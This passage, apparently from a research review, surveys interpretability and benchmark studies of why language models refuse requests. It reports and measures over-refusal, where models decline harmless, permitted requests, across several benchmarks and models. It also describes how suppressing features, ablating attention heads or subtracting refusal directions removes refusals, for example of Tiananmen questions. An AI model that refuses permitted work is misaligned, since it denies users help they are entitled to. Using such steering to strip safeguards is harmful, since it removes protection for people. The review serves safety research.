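One traced example shows that a combination of details can determine whether a model refuses. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it would advertise either substance on its own. The topic (cleaning) and the task (writing an advertisement) are both harmless, so neither category explains the refusal.

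In the graph, features for "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" activate a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals. Those activate the general harmful-request features, then features for refusing, and finally features that promote "I" as the first word. The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group at a time:

- Without the features for mixing dangers, the refusal features also weakened and the model wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning.
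- Without the harmful-request features, the model no longer refused immediately. It still had the specific knowledge of the danger, and wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.
- Without the features that mark the text as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the model opened with a warning. The assistant and refusal features normally hold such warnings back, which the researchers attribute to strong training towards a standard refusal.

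The second result shows that knowing about a specific danger can be separated from refusing. The specific knowledge can shape a reply without the general signal, and in this case the reply was arguably more useful than a refusal.

The danger of mixing bleach and ammonia is well known, so the model may recognise a memorised pair in much the same way it recognises a risky topic. If so, the pair is itself a narrow category, and the example does not show that the model can work out an unfamiliar danger from its parts. Another limitation is that the interventions pushed features to negative multiples of their normal activity, which goes well beyond switching them off. In a direct request for help making a bomb, features for the object and the action similarly combine before the harmful-request features respond.

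Refusals for lack of knowledge begin with the same word as safety refusals, but a different mechanism produces them. When the researchers asked which sport the invented person Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised. Its "can't answer" features appear to be active by default in any conversation, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features, the model guessed a sport, such as chess. A safety refusal, by contrast, has to be triggered. This difference fits Joad and colleagues' finding that many refusals unrelated to safety survive the removal of a safety direction.

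### A routing circuit

Attribution graphs do not explain why the model's attention gathers information from some tokens and not others. Frank (2026) studied attention directly in *How Alignment Routes*. The attention step in each layer consists of many heads, each of which draws information from its own selection of earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 1,152 heads in total.

Frank used 120 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was politically sensitive in China and the other was a close parallel, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989. The circuit in Qwen3-8B is therefore one for political censorship. Frank used harmful requests only for two other models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B.

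The first step in Qwen3-8B is detection, and by layers 15 and 16 the activations contain a signal that distinguishes the sensitive questions from their parallels. In an exploratory set of 17 prompts, the same keyword received different scores at layer 16 in different framings, so the signal already reflected some of the context as well as the keyword. The score alone did not determine how the model replied.

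One head at layer 17, which Frank calls the gate, seems to pass the signal on. Its attention concentrates on the sensitive word in sensitive questions, but on generic punctuation in the parallel questions. The gate writes information into the activation that later heads, including several in layers 22 and 23, strengthen towards refusal. These amplifying heads attend mostly to formatting and position, which suggests that they boost an existing signal instead of processing the question again.

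To test the gate, Frank recorded the model's short answer to the parallel question and measured how much less likely that answer became after the sensitive question. This drop is the baseline gap. Replacing the gate's activation on the sensitive question with its activation from the parallel question closed 1.13% of the gap. The reverse swap made the answer less likely by 0.34% of the gap. The combined effect is small, but it is very unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data matched it. Frank ran this test on only ten heads, chosen by earlier screening.

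The gap is an imperfect measure of refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square whether or not the model refuses, so a head that only carries the question's subject could also affect the gap. By automated labels, Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen.

Switching the gate off gives better evidence that it and the later heads act in sequence. The direct contribution to refusal fell for five of the six later heads that Frank tested and rose for the sixth. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing the gate reduced later contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten randomly chosen heads at similar depths. Feed-forward layers supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal across the 120 pairs, so attention is only part of the mechanism.

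Removing a single head may have little effect on whether a model refuses. In Phi-4-mini, Frank found a gate at layer 13 with larger internal effects (3.37% and 3.31% of the gap) than the one in Qwen3-8B. The model refused all 30 harmful requests both before and after that head was removed. In a second test, scored by human raters, refusals fell from 33 of 33 to 32 of 33. Removing ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. Gemma-2-2B still refused 29 of 30 requests after a broader intervention on groups of heads.

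Removing the gate does not change the outcome, which rules out the idea that one component detects the category and determines the reply by itself. The gate may still contribute when it is present, because other heads or the feed-forward layers may carry the same information. Single heads may matter even less in larger models. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and the strongest effect of any single head was always weaker in the larger one.

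### Changing the category and little else

Frank's steering experiment on Qwen3-8B comes closest to changing a request's category without changing its specifics. The steering direction was the average difference in activations between sensitive questions and their parallels at the detection layer. The two questions in each pair share their structure, so much of this difference reflects whether the subject is sensitive in China.

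Subtracting this direction from the Tiananmen questions reduced refusals from 100% to 0%. Adding it to the parallel questions about other countries made the model refuse some of them. At the highest strength, refusals reached 75% for the parallels to questions about internal Communist Party politics and Xinjiang. The model never refused the parallels to questions about Hong Kong and Falun Gong.

This is evidence that a broad category signal can cause a model to refuse a question outside that category. Other factors also matter, because adding the same signal had very different effects on different questions. However, each group contained only eight questions, and a model might not produce such strong signals on its own. The direction may also partly represent refusal itself, since the model was already refusing the Tiananmen questions that helped define it.

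Joad and colleagues' results make it less likely that the relevant category is simply the topic. They sorted their prompts into 18 subject areas and found that each of the 11 kinds of refusal drew on many of them, with politics and law appearing in all 11. They also had a language model rewrite prompts to keep the topic but change the appropriate reason for refusing. They then rebuilt the directions from the rewritten prompts and used them to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests. With directions built from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing such limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewrites towards safety produced smaller shifts, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two others had no clear effect. On balance, the directions seem to follow the reason for refusing more than the subject, although "harmful" is a coarse category.

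If over-refusal happens because the model mistakes a harmless request for a typical harmful one, the request's activation should shift in the same direction as those of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues measured how the activations of wrongly refused harmless prompts and refused harmful prompts each differ from those of answered harmless prompts. The cosine similarity of the two differences was only about 0.10 in their main data, though it rose to 0.39 when the harmful prompts came from XSTest. Wrongly refused requests therefore do not look like ordinary harmful requests that the model has scored too high. They could still share a risky-looking topic that triggers refusal by another path. The direction for wrongly refused requests was also less stable than the one for harmful requests.

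A weak form of the causal claim has good support. Broad signals, especially a general signal of harm, cause refusals, and researchers can produce or prevent refusals by changing them. There is little support for the stronger claim that a request's topic or task determines whether the model refuses before the specifics have any effect. The bleach example directly contradicts it, and the keyword scores in Qwen3-8B suggest that context enters before the gate. The specifics may still reach the general signal but receive too little weight, as in the toy model with category-heavy weights. None of these experiments measured those weights, which would require minimal pairs and a separate intervention on each component.

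## Whether judging harm and deciding to refuse are the same step

A model could take in every detail of a request, judge it harmless and still refuse. If this is common, the category hypothesis is wrong about where the mistake occurs, because the model recognised the request correctly. Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) make the fullest case for this view, arguing that chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the choice to refuse it.

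### Two positions and four groups of requests

The research started from the observation that a model may stop refusing a harmful request when the marker tokens after the user's text are removed. These markers contain no information about the request, and the model can already use the whole request at the last token of the user's text, so part of the refusal seems to form at the markers. This evidence is only suggestive, because without the markers the model may simply stop treating the text as a chat.

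Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at two points, the last token of the user's text and the last token of the full prompt. They sorted undisguised requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and answered, harmless but refused, and harmful but answered. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. The other two are more informative because the model's behaviour did not match the harmfulness of the request. The researchers checked which reference cluster each kind of error lay closer to.

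| Error | At the end of the user's text, closer to | At the end of the full prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |

Activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the user's text and by the model's behaviour at the last marker. The second result is expected, because the activation at the last marker produces the first word of the reply. The first result matters more, because if a model misclassified a harmless request as a typical harmful one, the activations for the two should be close together at the end of the user's text, and in these models they mostly were not.

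The result also fits poorly with a purely word-based account, in which alarming words would move harmless requests towards the harmful cluster. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested did misclassify many harmless questions in this way, but they mainly read the last layer, so their errors don't show what the activations contain at other layers.

However, a request can be closer to one cluster than to another without clearly belonging to either, as when the distances are 4.9 and 5.1. Maskey and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests in Llama-3.1-8B stayed among the answered requests for the same task even at the final token. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are tighter and further apart. It reached 0.45 for the five tasks but only 0.17 for refused against answered requests within a task. Both findings can be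 true if wrongly refused requests move towards the refused ones without joining them, and this small shift is enough to change the first word of the response.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Clusters don't show whether the model uses the information its activations contain. To test for a causal role, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, both taken at the last token of the user's text. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations on harmless requests made the models refuse them, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the two directions do different things.

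The reply-inversion test separates judging harm from deciding to refuse by reversing the usual link between harm and refusal words. The researchers stated what the user wanted, asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a request seem harmful should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that merely promotes refusal words should push it towards "No". Slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests.

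| Request | Unmodified | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

The researchers conclude that steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement and that steering along the refusal direction generally does not. The cake example is weak evidence for the second claim, since the answer was already "No" and the refusal direction had nothing to change. The bomb example is better evidence, because adding the refusal direction produced the answer that means "harmless", although the same direction makes models refuse ordinary requests. This would be strange if the direction represented harmfulness, but it makes sense if the direction promotes negative words.

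A commenter on an online forum objected that answering "No" is not refusing. A model that truly refused would decline to answer, so the test might show that the refusal direction doesn't control refusal at all. One of the researchers replied that "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce whichever words express refusal in context. In this test, the instructions allowed only "No" or "Certainly". The researcher accepted that this effect may be shallower than true refusal, and expected that without the forced choice the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say "No".

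The reply answers the objection but narrows the conclusion. The two directions still have opposite effects on the same question, so they are not interchangeable. But the test distinguishes a judgement of harm only from a tendency to produce refusal words. It does not show whether the model also has a separate concept of declining a request.

Asking about harm may also create a judgement that the model would not otherwise make. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) describe a case in which a model could identify something when asked but didn't use that knowledge in its reply. They inserted an irrelevant harm-related word into harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B did not reliably refuse. In a separate chat, they asked the model which word had been put there by accident. Even where the model named it with a probability above 90%, the word raised the refusal rate by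 19 to 33 percentage points, depending on its position. In a related test on harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request.

The clustering result does not depend on such a question, because it uses activations from the end of the user's text in the ordinary request.

### Specific judgements and a more general refusal

If a coarse category drives refusal, it matters where in the model the coarseness arises. Zhao's team found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues showed that refusal directions are still not identical. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also describes harmfulness as varied, a subspace built from many narrower concepts with one dominant direction.

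The experiment with inserted words shows a similar narrowing. At the inserted word, 70 to 88% of the change in activation was specific to that word, and the change barely predicted refusal (rank correlation about 0.2). Just before the reply, a component shared by different harm words dominated the change, and the correlation with refusal was 0.65.

This nearly reverses the order the hypothesis proposes. The representation at the end of the user's text keeps some information about the kind of harm, and the signal just before the reply loses much of it. A topic could still affect how easily that signal becomes active, but the signal can be coarse even if the model didn't start by inferring a coarse topic.

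Separate harmfulness directions could also explain why errors cluster by topic. A model might judge fraud requests accurately but weapons requests poorly because it learned the two from different examples. Its mistakes would then be concentrated in weapons requests, even if it considered every detail of a request.

### A detector that uses the internal judgement

If a model's internal judgement of harm stays correct when its refusal decision is wrong, reading that judgement directly should catch some of the errors. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, on harmful requests that the chat model had failed to refuse. When the chat model was Qwen2 and the requests used persuasive arguments, Latent Guard classified 75%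 correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the chat model had refused, so it was not simply flagging everything as harmful.

Latent Guard's success supports the idea that models sometimes judge a request correctly and then act wrongly, but the detector is not a general improvement over trained classifiers. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested Latent Guard and the trained classifier Llama Guard 3 on plain harmful requests and on harmless ones, including the XSTest questions. Latent Guard had an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful request receives a higher harm score than a random harmless one) of 0.959, compared with 0.994 for Llama Guard 3. With thresholds set so that only 1% of harmless requests triggered a false alarm, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of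 the harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%.

These results need not conflict. A trained classifier may be excellent on direct requests but fail on persuasive wording that it rarely saw in training. Most models in the later study were also much smaller than those in the original, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. But even in the favourable test, the internal signal misclassified a quarter of the persuasive requests, so a failure to act on a correct judgement can't explain every harmful answer.

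Refusal rates alone cannot show whether a model's judgement of harm is damaged or whether the model ignores an intact judgement. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these failures call for opposite remedies. The first needs more or better safety data, while the second needs a repair to the link between judgement and refusal. The researchers tried to distinguish the two with a probe trained on other inputs, but withdrew the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

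### How well the separation holds up

The best-replicated part of the finding is that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families, including versions from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated harmful from harmless requests almost equally well in the modified and original versions (AUROC differed by at most 0.003), so removing the refusal direction evidently left the information about harm in place.

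The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions is less convincing evidence. In the same study, two ways of summarising the same prompts at the same layer gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart. One took the maximum of each activation dimension across the tokens, and the other used only the last token. Llorente-Saguer concludes that each method finds its own direction and that the angle does not show whether the model has one underlying feature or several. Harmfulness and refusal directions are usually taken from different tokens, so the choice of token may explain some of the angle between them.

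In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports that in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's text had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to a refusal direction taken later. When both directions came from the end of the user's text, the similarity was 0.977. That high value is nearly automatic because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests, but it means the low value cannot show that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts without support from the error groups or from steering.

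Punctuation can also confound measurements at the last token of the user's text, where a direction that appears to represent harm could instead represent a full stop. Every harmful request in AdvBench, a widely used test set, ends with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless requests in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, and removed the punctuation before computing any directions.

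The separation also depends on depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same overall structure in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar in the middle layers, around layer 12, began to diverge at about layer 20 and were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. In the experiments by Zong and colleagues, copying middle-layer weights between models transferred much of the refusal behaviour. Judging harm and refusing may therefore share much of their computation before they become distinguishable, rather than being two sharply separate steps.

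Replications of the reply-inversion test have had mixed results. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test at matched steering strength, with a random direction as a control, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and instead pushed them towards "safe". The study's causal evidence therefore comes from Qwen, where two thirds of the answers stayed the same.

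For larger models, whose activations are often unavailable, there is only indirect evidence. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 300 requests, each in three wordings. The models first predicted whether they would refuse and rated the harm, then received the same request in a new chat. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted correctly 93% of the time. It predicted 60 refusals that it did not make and made only 3 that it had not predicted. Llama 3.1 405B also tended to predict refusals that it did not make. GPT-5.2's errors were more evenly split, with 45 refusals predicted but not made and 55 made but not predicted.

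Gondil suggests that the models recognise such requests as harmful but refuse them less readily than they predict. This is consistent with a gap between judging harm and refusing, though a model's prediction is only indirect evidence of the judgement behind its reply. A model may also be right to answer a request that it rates as somewhat harmful. The Claude models made wrong predictions more often for weapons than for hate speech, which could be due to either the topic itself or the larger overlap between legitimate and harmful questions about weapons.

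### What the decision to refuse draws on

If refusal follows the judgement imperfectly, we need to know which parts of the judgement affect it. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. The experiment copied part of the activation from one request to the other and measured how much of the effect of a full copy this reproduced. The copied part began with one direction that carries moral content and was eventually expanded to 16.

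Copying all 16 directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and little on the wider moral information available to it. The evidence is limited because the uncertainty interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero, and because OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a separate test.

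The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal is not cleanly separable from moral judgement and draws on more than a single harm signal. Copying the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction also lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a firm conclusion.

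These results count against the simplest form of the category hypothesis, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it mistakes the request for one typical of a harmful category. In many of the errors Zhao's team examined, the activation at the end of the user's text was on the correct side of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

A narrower version of the hypothesis remains possible. The model may judge the specifics correctly but give that judgement too little weight against a coarse signal when it chooses its first word. The toy model with category-heavy weights behaves this way. OLMo's reliance on a narrow harm signal makes this mechanism plausible in at least one model, but that signal represents general harm, not a topic such as weapons or a task such as translation.

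## How often harmless requests are refused, and what the tests show

If models decide mostly by category, their errors should cluster on requests whose category and specifics call for different decisions. Testing this requires both harmful and harmless requests from the same category. Most over-refusal benchmarks don't include both, because they were designed to find wrong refusals rather than explain them.

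### What each benchmark holds fixed

XSTest contains 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Röttger and colleagues wrote them by hand, then made the smallest edits they could to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. The features a safe question shares with its counterpart depend on the type. The table shows six types, with the proportion of questions that two models fully refused in 2023.

| Type | Example | Shared with the unsafe counterpart | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
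|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double meanings | Where to buy a can of coke | A word | 28% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | Building a weapon in Minecraft | The action and object | 96% | 0% |
| Definitions | What LSD is | The topic | 40% | 4% |
| Historical events | What happened on the Trail of Tears | The topic | 32% | 0% |
| Privacy, public figures | Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth | The kind of information | 12% | 8% |
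| Privacy, fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | The kind of information | 44% | 52% |

A model that sorted perfectly by topic would answer the question about coke, since soft drinks are a harmless topic. If a model refuses it, the model either reacted to the word or got the topic wrong. Questions about definitions and historical events test the hypothesis better because they are harmless requests about sensitive topics. Llama 2 refused definition questions more often than questions with double meanings, but the difference is only three questions, and a model that refuses to define "LSD" could be reacting to the word or the topic.

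The safe contexts fit the hypothesis best. Only the setting makes these questions harmless, and Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 when it ran with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without those instructions, full refusals fell from 96% to 60% on safe contexts and from 38% to 14% overall. The network was the same, so much of the error came from how cautious the instructions made it.

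*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts generated by a model rather than written by hand. Mixtral 8x7B, a lightly restricted model, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and rewrote each into five that should be safe but look risky. Three other models voted on which rewrites were harmless, leaving 80,000. A harder subset contains the roughly 1,000 that at least three leading models refused.

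Each rewritten request stays close to the category of its harmful source, but the two can differ in many details at once. For example, a request about killing someone might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The benchmark's 600 harmful requests are a separate set and aren't matched to the rewritten ones. The benchmark can therefore show how often models refuse risky-looking requests in each category, but not which detail they missed.

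Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) covered 44 categories in *FalseReject*. They extracted people, places, objects and concepts from harmful requests, and had one model use them to write requests that look harmful but are not. Another model judged whether the results were unsafe. They kept a request only if at least one model refused it. For the test set of about 1,100 requests, human annotators picked ones that seem sensitive but are safe to answer given enough context.

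Some of these requests omit the details that determine whether they are harmful. The model then has little to judge by except what such requests are usually for, so a refusal may reflect a cautious guess about the missing context rather than the neglect of specifics that the hypothesis proposes. FalseReject partly allows for this by scoring direct refusals separately from full answers and from partial answers that address the safe reading. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of the requests, but gave either a full or a safe partial answer to 99.7%.

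### Rates in 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports an August 2026 screen of six commercial models on 7,664 requests from ten public test sets. Each model received each request once. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model itself refused.

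| Test set | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 32.8 | 6.2 | 25.9 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| FalseReject | 45.2 | 15.7 | 36.7 | 26.3 | 15.2 | 27.1 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 97.8 | 80.8 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench, harmful | 98.4 | 59.7 | 94.2 | 71.2 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

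On XSTest, a refusal rate of 0.4% is one question and 2.8% is seven. XSTest has the clearest contrasts of the benchmarks, but these models make too few errors on it to show where errors cluster. They still make many errors on FalseReject, which lacks matched harmful requests.

These figures don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because the harder sets consist of requests that models had already refused. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of Anthropic's set of harmless requests in sensitive areas, and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Opus 4.5 mainly refused requests about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

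The judges were fairly reliable. One of the study's authors labelled 100 replies without seeing the judges' verdicts, and matched the judges on 91% of the replies where the two judges agreed with each other. In most of the mismatches, the judges counted the reply as declined and the human counted it as an answer. Refusals were fairly stable. The models received each harmless request they had refused another four times, and gave a mixture of answers and refusals to between 2% and 15% of these requests, though looser counting rules gave much higher shares.

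### Refusals that don't come from the model

A user may get no answer because a separate classifier run by the provider stops the request before or during generation, because the model writes a refusal, or because a filter withholds the finished reply.

About 74% of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset came from the classifier, which blocked 17.4% of requests. The model itself gave written refusals to another 6.2%, the lowest figure in its row. That is consistent with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model. Including the blocked requests brings the total to 23.6%, which puts Opus 5 fourth of the six.

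The classifier also explains why Opus 5 has the lowest figure in the HarmBench row. The model itself refused 59.7% of those harmful requests, but the classifier had blocked another 34.6%, so at most about 6% got an answer.

Providers sometimes accept these false alarms on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company's classifiers are set to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, because a classifier that blocks only clear cases would miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a more extreme case. At launch, the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. This is refusal by topic, but people chose the topic and a separate system enforced it. A researcher who counted those blocks as the model's own refusals would find strong but misleading support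 for the category hypothesis.

### Whether the harmless requests are harmless

An over-refusal rate also depends on the benchmark's labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*ORFUZZ*, 2025) asked 20 people to rate a tenth of the requests in several test sets, along with replies from five small open models. By majority vote, the raters judged about half of the sampled requests from OR-Bench's hard subset harmful, although the benchmark labels all of them safe. One request, about expressing controversial opinions online while avoiding detection, received a harm rating of 0.975 out of 1. The average harm rating for XSTest's safe questions was much lower, at 0.17.

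The raters also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and about a third of the OR-Bench requests received ratings between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, half the raters accepted a request for a convincing replica university degree to use as a stage prop, while the other half suspected fraud.

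The way the hard subset was built could produce such a high share of doubtful labels. Cui and colleagues calculated that if 10% of the rewritten requests were harmful before filtering, 1.8% would still be harmful afterwards. Out of 80,000 requests, that is 1,440, more than the whole hard subset contains. Leading models are especially likely to refuse harmful requests, so selecting the requests they refuse concentrates the remaining harmful ones in the hard subset.

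Relabelling changes the results considerably. By the raters' count, Gemma 2 9B refused about three quarters of the sampled OR-Bench requests, but only 32% of the sample were refusals of requests the raters considered harmless. Many of the other refusals may have been correct, given the details of the requests.

### Requests on the same topic

With matched pairs, two refusal rates are enough to show that a model distinguishes at least some of the pairs. A model handles a pair correctly if it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. This gives

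share of pairs handled correctly ≥ refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

because the pairs in which the model refuses both requests cannot outnumber its refusals of harmless ones. In 2023, GPT-4 refused all but one of XSTest's unsafe questions and fully or partly refused 8.4% of the safe ones, so it must have distinguished about nine pairs in ten. Scores that leave out the unsafe half lose this information. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, reports XSTest refusals on the 250 safe questions alone, but scores both sides of its own 1,539 held-out pairs.

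However, the harmful and harmless requests in many XSTest pairs differ in topic. JailbreakBench, another set in the August screen, is more useful here because its harmless requests cover the same themes as its harmful ones. The six models refused 3% to 10% of the harmless requests and 70% to 96% of the harmful ones. A model that refused by topic alone would have refused both about equally often.

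The same study tested this more directly, using 265 requests for something usable, such as a procedure or a script, that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each was rewritten to ask only for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting had made no difference. The topic evidently did not decide these cases. The change of task might have, but the rewriting also changed the wording.

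*ORFuzz* reports a contrary result. It combined four harmless tasks (counting words, ignoring, repeating and translating) with harmful sentences from AdvBench. For example, one request was to count the words in "How to make a bomb?" Refusals of requests that raters considered harmless ranged from 27% of the sample for Mistral 7B to 87% for Llama-3.1-8B. These models gave the task too little weight, as a model that sorts requests by topic would. But the quoted sentence is a complete harmful request, so the models may have understood its details but failed to recognize that nobody was asking them to fulfil it.

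### Whether errors follow categories

Over-refusal varies by subject. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless borderline questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. This could mean that models react more strongly to some topics, but the questions about hate may also be closer to harmful requests.

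Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models. On the full OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.7% for Airavata-7B. They broke results down further by demographic group, not by subject. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless statements overall but 16.3% of those mentioning Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused a statement by someone proud of being Jewish. The group's name is both the topic of the statement and a word that often appears in hateful text, so either the topic or the word could have triggered the refusal.

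Across the models in the audit, over-refusal and harmful answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Cui and colleagues had found a strong trade-off in 32 models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and *SSP-Bench* reports 0.84. The studies used different models and measures. Cui's team used the hard subset and counted every answer to a harmful request as a failure, while Al Hasan and Biswas used the full set and counted only answers with harmful content. Their measure of harmful answers is also less dependable, since ratings from their two judge models agreed closely on over-refusal (0.99) but poorly on harmful answers (0.36).

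Under the toy model, if chat models differed mainly in their refusal threshold, we would see a trade-off between the two errors. Anthropic reports one within a single subject, cybersecurity, where Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. If models differed mainly in how much weight they gave the category, both errors should rise together, which neither correlation shows. But the harmful requests in these tests are mostly undisguised, and a model that relied heavily on the category would refuse those too, so the comparison can't rule out such weighting.

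### Separating categories from words

Topics and words usually occur together, so refusal rates alone don't show which of them a model reacts to. The example here uses four harmless questions that combine two topics with two verbs. The percentages are invented to show what each explanation would predict if it alone accounted for refusals.

| Question | Topic | Alarming verb | Refusals if topic matters | Refusals if the word matters |
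|---|---|---|---|---|
| What killed Abraham Lincoln? | Violence | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| What ended Abraham Lincoln's life? | Violence | No | 30% | 2% |
| What kills a Python process? | Programming | Yes | 2% | 30% |
| What ends a Python process? | Programming | No | 2% | 2% |

A benchmark that contained only the first and last questions would record 30% and 2% under both explanations, so the middle two are needed to tell the explanations apart. The average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two estimates the effect of topic. The average of the rows with the alarming verb minus the average of the rows without it estimates the effect of the word.

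There is good evidence that wording has some effect on refusals when the topic stays fixed. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang and colleagues took harmless OR-Bench requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym unconnected to harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points, so topic alone cannot explain the drop. But the researchers chose the words they expected to matter most, and because the requests were selected for being refused, even a 28-point drop leaves many refusals that need another explanation.

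A full test would add a harmful version of each combination, giving eight groups of requests. If the model weighs the specifics properly, it should refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones, whatever the topic and wording. If it relies on topic, it should make mistakes where the topic is misleading, beyond those that individual words explain.

The sentences would also need the same grammatical form. In *Mood Matters* (2026), over-refusal reached 25% for harmless requests phrased as commands and 30% for those phrased as statements, the two forms with the most wrong refusals. The test would need many topics and words, since a single pair might be unusual, and harder requests than these four, which current models would almost certainly answer.

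Zhang and colleagues used part of this design when they crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of a harm-related word and a neutral word of the same length. Subtracting the result for the neutral word removed the effect of merely adding a word. But they attached the words to the end of finished prompts and did not vary topic and harmfulness independently, so the experiment measures sensitivity to words but not to category.

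## What happens inside a model when it refuses a harmless request

Researchers can tell from refusal rates that a model handled a request wrongly, but to find out which part of the request it reacted to, they have to trace the refusal through the model's layers. Anthropic's interpretability team found a good example of a wrong refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku while looking for something else.

### A question about detecting bombs

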